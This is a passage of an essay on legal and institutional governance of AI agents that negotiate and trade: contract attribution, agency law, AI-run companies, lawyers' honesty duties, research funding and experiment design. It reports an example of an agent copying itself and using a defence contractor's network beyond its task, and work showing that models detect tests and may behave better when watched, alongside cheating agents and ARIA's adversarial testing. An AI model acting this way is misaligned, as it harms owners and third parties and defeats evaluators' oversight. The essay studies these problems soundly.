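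The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed attribution more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a country has enacted it. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whom an automated action is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. A party can't rely on an automated action that the other side couldn't reasonably have expected if the first party knew this or should have known it. For example, a supplier would have to question an order for 50,000 chairs from a hotel with twenty rooms, but an order for 500 might look normal.

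In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is closer to a dispute between two agents. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. The court held that the exchange had no right to do so. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer had known and intended. This works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it would work less well for a language model, because nobody chooses the model's offers in advance and the person who wrote its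 instructions may never have considered the situation.

The hotel would probably owe the $3,000 under these rules, however many copies it ran. Liability for breaking a contract generally doesn't depend on fault, so the hotel couldn't defend itself by showing that it had supervised its agents carefully. The supplier's main difficulty would be proving that the copy was the hotel's, or collecting the money if the hotel couldn't pay.

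### Registration, agency law and companies run by AI

A register is one way to make an agent's owner easy to find. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that enters a contract to be registered to a person or firm that is responsible for everything the agent does. They point out that human identity is partly a legal invention too. Qin rulers in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to make taxation easier, and firms today must register before they can sue in a state's courts.

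Hadfield and Koh also see a problem with holding owners liable for everything their agents do. The law rarely holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor avoid, and owners are giving their agents increasingly vague instructions. This objection is stronger for accidents than for broken contracts. If a purchasing agent damages a stranger's computer system in some bizarre way, its owner can plausibly object to paying. A company has less reason to object to paying for a broken contract to buy chairs, because it chose to buy them through an agent.

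Agency law, the rules on people who act for others, already deals with vague instructions. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, lists an agent's main duties, which are to stay within its authority, interpret its instructions as the principal would reasonably want, tell the principal about important facts, and sometimes ask for clarification. A human buyer with these duties would probably have asked whether a colleague had already ordered chairs.

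Agency law also protects the supplier. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the hotel is bound by the order if its own conduct made it reasonable for the supplier to believe that the agent was authorized to place it. This holds even if the hotel had secretly set a limit of $5,000.

Agency law fits AI agents imperfectly, though. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of that law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Its comments treat computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This matters when a buyer's agent has neither real nor apparent authority, because the supplier can usually sue a human agent who wrongly claimed authority but can't sue a program.

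Kolt raises two other limits. A duty to disclose what an agent knows is hard to apply when researchers can't reliably establish what a model knows. Pay, supervision and punishment, the usual ways of keeping an agent loyal, may be ineffective for agents whose decisions people can't interpret and are too fast to follow.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will need to identify AI agents as well as their owners. In their opening example, a homeowner lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from several companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one decided to use the contractor's connection.

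In their terms, thin identity means that the law can connect an AI's action to a responsible human. Thick identity means dividing AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the units directly. They think thin identity alone is too weak, and compare it to a legal system in which Walmart could be liable for a murder by an employee but the employee could not. The employee can prevent the murder by not committing it, but Walmart often can't foresee or prevent it.

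Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would work as follows:

1. The A-corp can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.
2. Its human owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate. An order for chairs binds the A-corp only if it carries this certificate, no matter which copy sends it.
3. The manager can give other agents narrower permissions, such as a right to spend up to $5,000.
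4. The A-corp owns the money and computing power that its agents need, so a court can take away something that matters to their goals.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from the fourth point. A manager that gave control to an AI with different goals could lose the A-corp's resources, so managers have reason to choose and check their subordinates carefully. A-corps that do this badly would run out of money and computing power. Those that survive should behave like single agents that want to avoid paying damages.

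The table compares the three approaches in harder versions of the chair case.

| | The copy ignored a secret spending limit | Nobody can trace the copy | The party responsible has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The hotel pays, if it answers for everything its agent does | The supplier should have refused an unregistered agent | The supplier loses, unless owners must carry insurance |
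| Agency law | The hotel pays if the order reasonably looked authorised | The supplier has nobody to sue | The supplier loses |
| A-corp | The A-corp pays if the order carried a valid certificate | Without a certificate, the A-corp has made no contract | The supplier gets only what the A-corp owns |

Registration and the A-corp both let a supplier check an agent before dealing with it, which agency law alone does not. For an ordinary purchase, they would have much the same effect. The A-corp's additional features are useful mainly when the owner couldn't have prevented the harm, and even then their advantage depends on agents having stable goals that a fine can frustrate. Hadfield and Koh note that recent work has challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences. Competition might eventually eliminate badly run A-corps, as Arbel and colleagues expect, but their creditors would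 lose money in the meantime.

The A-corp could also bring back the problem of new names. An owner could let one A-corp go bankrupt and start another the next day, much as some people do with ordinary companies. An authority could use the register of owners to refuse a new certificate to someone whose last three A-corps left unpaid debts. It could also require each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of money, because an A-corp with $1,000 has little to lose by breaking a $20,000 contract.

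Other scholars think legal personhood is the wrong remedy. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who considers it neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has recognised nonhuman persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers for two thousand years, but always through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent can act without any legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge. If Rajagopalan is right, the human owner is the most important part of an A-corp, and simpler rules that always link an agent to a human might serve most of the same purposes.

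CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) reports that Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Such companies might also bring lawsuits themselves. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical market-research agent that sues a data provider for failing to deliver. For now, agents lack legal personhood, so the agent's owner would have to sue.

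### What a representative owes the other side

A human representative works for the client but also has duties to the other party. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to that party. The comments to those rules allow ordinary bargaining, because people don't normally treat a claim about the lowest acceptable price as a statement of fact. A lawyer selling a used car for a client could therefore exaggerate how firm the price was, but could not deny that the car had been in an accident. Lawyers who break the rule can lose their licence.

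Reports that Anthropic is interested in how lawyers handle this all come from one Financial Times article from October 2026. *‘The Art of the AI Deal’* (Parekh, 2026) gives its title as "Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals". *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the newspaper relied on two people with knowledge of the talks and that Anthropic declined to comment. The company reportedly wants to know how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome, and how wary an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Several outlets in different languages have repeated the story without independently confirming it. The story describes consultations, not a finished policy.

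Colliander compares a proposed document, in which the user confirms the agent's task and rules, to a power of attorney. Such a document could protect the other side too. If the hotel's agent had shown the supplier a signed limit of $5,000, the supplier would have known not to accept a $20,000 order. The hotel could disclose this limit and keep its bargaining position, because the limit wouldn't reveal the highest price the hotel would pay per chair.

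Anthropic's report on Project Swap, its experiment with books, also draws on the rules for human representatives. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Testing that understanding would be unusual for a human profession, but it addresses the main weakness Anthropic found in its agents.

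Agents lost little by being considerate to the other side in that experiment. According to Colliander, agents told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to Opus raised the score by about six times as much. Considerate agents could lose much more in a market where the other agents are ruthless.

Lawyers generally have a duty to be honest with their opponents but no duty to reach a reasonable outcome, so a client may win a very one-sided settlement as long as nobody lied. If developers train agents to protect the other side's interests as well, they will hold the agents to a stricter standard than the law requires of lawyers. Some users may welcome this, but they should know about it before the agent bargains for them.

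Copying also raises the question of conflicts of interest. A law firm usually can't represent both sides of a dispute, because its lawyers share a loyalty to the firm and may share clients' secrets. In Project Deal, copies of the same model represented both buyers and sellers. They had separate instructions, so they didn't automatically have access to each other's negotiating limits, but the same company had trained them all and could have given every copy the same standard for a fair compromise. Two clients might willingly accept that shared standard if they were told about it, as people do when they hire one mediator.

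## The research proposed to fill the gaps

Agent registers, AI-run companies and licences for AI representatives are still mostly proposals. To find out whether they would work, researchers need to test agents under different rules and compare the results. Several research programmes include plans to do this, but they differ on what to study first.

### What the main programmes would measure

In the cooperative AI programme they set out in 2020, Dafoe and colleagues treat understanding, communication, commitment and institutions as things researchers can build and test. Their traffic examples suggest what the tests might look like. A self-driving car should recognise that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen it, and should communicate well enough to drive in close convoy with another company's car. A driver waiting for a parking space would let other cars pass if their drivers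 could commit to not taking it. A navigation app could act as an institution if it shortened everyone's journey and still gave each driver a reason to follow its directions. In each case, researchers could measure how much the drivers gain.

Clifton's agenda focuses on destructive conflict. It uses the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations of why rational states go to war: they can't commit to a settlement, they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they can't divide what they are fighting over. An experiment could remove these causes one at a time to see when agents stop fighting.

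Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, want to study large populations of agents in their own right instead of using them to simulate people. They think a true agent society needs four properties:

- Each agent has its own objective and can pursue it even against the goals of the system.
- The agents share rules, with consequences for breaking them.
- The agents make their own decisions.
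- There are enough agents, interacting for long enough, to produce patterns that no single agent would show.

Lee and colleagues think no existing system has all four properties. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer working on the same code share one goal, and two agents haggling over a price are too small a group. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large enough, but outsiders can't tell how far users control what their agents post.

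They propose making each property adjustable, for example by changing how often a platform audits its agents. Researchers could then see how the changes affect trade, conflicts of interest, unsafe behaviour and the system as a whole. If agents in a prediction market copied the earliest bets, for instance, researchers could delay the publication of bets and see whether the market's forecasts improved. One drawback of their definition is that it requires shared rules from the start, so it excludes groups that begin without rules, which are the ones where researchers could watch an institution form.

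Agents will also deal with people. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose experiments that vary the share of AI agents in a group, how transparent the agents are and whether they coordinate with each other. In an earlier experiment that they cite, even a few simple bots that behaved randomly helped people coordinate.

Other researchers start from the institutions. *Governance by Design* (2026) takes sixteen of them from the theories of the sociologist Talcott Parsons and offers them as a checklist. It predicts that an agent society missing any of their functions will fail in a characteristic way. Gurney and Morstatter would instead search for rules that suit what agents can do, such as copying themselves, and check which rules survive when members leave or turn hostile. Researchers could use each approach to test the other. For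 example, if the search found successful societies with nothing like a court, that would count against the checklist.

The most ambitious experiments would test whole social processes. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *system level safety evaluations*, proposes checking whether democratic decisions and scientific consensus withstand attacks by many coordinated agents.

### Who funds the work in 2026

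The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, is spending nearly £50 million on a programme to help agents coordinate securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes three parts: open-source tools, fundamental research and a competition called the Arena. Each agent in the Arena will receive a task and a set of security rules, such as not leaking certain data, and will score points for completing the task and for following the rules. Some teams will enter only to make other agents break their rules.

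According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has started with seven tool-building projects and two theory teams, but the Arena competition is still to come. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) advertised a contract of up to £10 million to build the Arena. ARIA has also funded short preparatory studies. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro describes one on how agents that don't trust each other can negotiate and enforce contracts. The programme dropped "AI Game Theory" as a core research topic in February, so the programme may reveal more about secure communication than about bargaining.

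ARIA is also funding a joint call for research, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, with the foundation itself, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and Google.org. The call offered up to $1 million per project and closed on 8 August 2026, with decisions due in the autumn. One criterion is that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. Companies can take part but can't lead a project.

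The Cooperative AI Foundation had earlier given $500,000 to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University for 2021 to 2025. The foundation's other work includes a report on multi-agent risks, PhD fellowships and a contest using Concordia, Google DeepMind's software for simulating groups of agents. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* lists a past project on using limited observations to detect collusion in large populations of agents.

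These funders have supported theory, software and simulations, but Anthropic ran the main market experiments with real principals, Project Deal and Project Swap. A company can recruit its own staff for such experiments and has easy access to its own models, but it has less reason to find out how those models perform alongside a competitor's.

### Why the results are hard to generalise

Running a simulated market 100 times with the same model in every role doesn't produce 100 independent societies. The same arithmetic applies to judges who tend to make the same mistakes. If the choice of model accounts for a fifth of the variation in results and chance for the rest, 100 runs of one model count as only about 5 independent runs for a conclusion about AI agents in general. Ten runs on each of ten models count as about 36. Even that figure is optimistic, because models from different companies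 learn from much of the same text. For a conclusion about one particular model, though, all 100 of its runs count.

Agents within a run aren't independent of each other either, as the title of *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) indicates. A market with 69 agents therefore counts as one observation of a market, not 69.

Some studies run even a single model only a few times. *The Energy Society* (2026), in which agents need energy to stay active, used five runs per setting and warns against reading much into small differences. If a market collapses in 45 per cent of all runs, researchers who do only five will miss this about one time in twenty. With 30 runs, they would be about as likely to miss a collapse that happens 10 per cent of the time. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 runs of a simulated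 online forum and compared them with 30 periods of activity on a real one.

Running a simulation more times doesn't help if its design produces the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, and many of the reported group effects disappeared or reversed, including the loss of detail when agents pass a message along a chain. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checking that a simulation's results are robust before drawing scientific claims from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using such simulations to generate hypotheses and try out interventions before a field experiment.

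Much of this criticism concerns simulations meant to represent people. When the agents themselves are the subject, they don't need to resemble people, but they do need to behave in the laboratory as they would in a real market. They might not, for several reasons.

In most laboratory markets, the experimenter writes the principals' preferences, for example by telling an agent that a lamp is worth exactly $80 to its owner. Real owners rarely know such a number, and in Project Swap the agents' ignorance about their owners did more harm than poor trading. Experiments with written preferences leave that problem out.

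Laboratory markets also tend to lack determined cheats. A simulated cheat may try only the tricks its prompt suggests, while a person who can keep the money may work on a fraud for weeks. ARIA's attacking teams should help, since they can win prizes.

Agents may also behave better when they suspect a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. Imaginary shops and round numbers make a test easier to recognise. Giving agents real work for real owners would remove many of these clues.

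Finally, results go out of date as new models are released. Fish and colleagues had to rerun their pricing experiment to find out whether a newer model would still overcharge. Researchers could keep a market's rules and goods fixed and repeat the test whenever a major model is released. They would also learn whether a problem is shrinking as models improve.

### An experiment with real owners and paid cheats

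A more demanding version of Project Deal could address most of these problems. Each market would have 30 members of the public, each with $100 and belongings to sell. Twenty-seven would trade normally. The organisers would pay the other three to cheat, for example by lying about their goods or failing to deliver them, and let them keep part of what they took. Everyone would agree beforehand to trade in a market that might contain cheats, and the organisers would refund the victims afterwards. An inspector would record the condition of every item in advance, so that researchers could tell which descriptions were false.

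The experiment would vary three things:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | All agents in a market use one model | Agents use models from four companies |
| Identity | Each person has one permanent name | Anyone can take a new name at any time |
| Enforcement | None | A judge orders cheats to pay and publishes the names of those who refuse |

This gives eight combinations. Six markets for each would make 48, and the single-model markets should use six different models between them so that the results don't depend on any one model. Another 24 markets, in which people trade for themselves, would show how well the same identity and enforcement rules work without agents. The 72 markets would need 2,160 people, and their budgets would total $216,000. That should leave enough of a $1 million grant for staff and inspectors.

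The main measure would be the average amount that cheats take from each honest participant. Suppose this average typically varies by about $10 between markets under the same rules. Comparing the 24 agent markets that have permanent names with the 24 that don't would then detect a true difference of $8 about four times in five. To detect equally reliably whether permanent names help more when there is a judge, the difference between their effects with and without a judge would have to be about $16.

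The model of medieval trade predicts that the judge will help a great deal when names are permanent and very little when a cheat can return under a new one. Suppose that when people trade for themselves, cheats take $30 per honest participant with neither the judge nor permanent names, $5 with both, and nearly $30 with the judge alone. If the agent markets showed much the same pattern, with one AI model and with several, this would be good evidence that the institution carries over to AI agents. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern held when the experiment was repeated with newer models.

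If losses fell to $5 among people but stayed near $30 among agents, the institution would not have worked for agents, at least in this form. Cheats might have run many copies of an agent under a good name before the first complaint, or honest agents might not have checked the judge's list. Researchers could test the second explanation by having the market automatically block anyone on the list. If losses then fell, the judge would still be useful, but the market couldn't rely on agents to look up names as people do.

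The researchers would also have to measure the gains from honest trade, because a rule that made every agent too suspicious to buy anything would eliminate those gains along with the fraud.

### Whether agents are too unpredictable

Some researchers doubt that experiments like this can predict much. Even in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, you generally have to run a pattern to find out what it will eventually do. Agents that read the news, make plans and respond to each other are far more complicated, and a small change in a prompt can alter the result. Experimenters can try only a tiny fraction of the possible starting conditions.

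But a prediction can be useful without covering every detail. In Ashery and co-authors' naming experiments, one could safely predict that a population would settle on one name, though it was hard to tell whether that name would be F or J. Similarly, a market operator doesn't need to know who will buy the bicycle to know whether permanent names reduce fraud.

The sceptics' best response is that averages are least reliable when the stakes are highest. In a bank run, each withdrawal gives other customers a reason to withdraw, so a bank can look stable until shortly before it fails. Averages from ordinary trading would give little warning of such a failure. Experimenters can look for conditions that cause a collapse, as engineers do when they load a beam until it breaks. This only partly answers the objection, because the experimenters may still miss the conditions that matter.

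### Whether good rules make prediction unnecessary

If agents are hard to predict, it might be better to design institutions that work however agents behave. For example, a marketplace could hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. This protects the buyer whether the seller's agent is dishonest, confused or one of fifty copies. ARIA similarly believes that work on coordination can progress separately from work on intelligence and alignment, "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

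Such rules are most convincing against direct losses such as theft, and do less about harm from many agents' combined choices. Holding payments doesn't stop sellers from fixing prices, and ARIA itself warns that agents with cryptographic skills might form cartels against people. Side effects can also depend on the agents. In Ezaki and colleagues' work, publishing traffic counts helped some groups and delayed others. With robust rules, designers therefore have less to predict, but they still have to test the rules on agents that try to get around them.

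### Whether aligning individual agents should come first

Many AI safety researchers would start with individual agents. An agent that doesn't want what its principal wants will represent that principal badly in any market, and may try to undermine the market's rules. An improvement to a model also benefits its users everywhere. And if one AI system became far more capable than the others, its goals would matter much more than how agents deal with each other. Even without such a system, capable and well-aligned agents might work out how to cooperate by themselves.

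As the pricing agents and the overloaded server showed, agents can each serve their principals loyally and still produce a bad result together. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) therefore argues that alignment will depend on institutions as well as on individual models. But it accepts that an institution can make a group of agents more effective without directing them towards anything good, so people need to keep authority over the group's goals.

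The argument for aligning individual agents seems strongest when agents might deceive their own principals, because courts and contracts assume that somebody can speak for each side. It is weaker as a reason to postpone work on institutions. Funders can support both, and ARIA considers multi-agent settings underserved compared with single-agent ones. Courts, registers and professional standards take years to build, and agents are already negotiating with suppliers.
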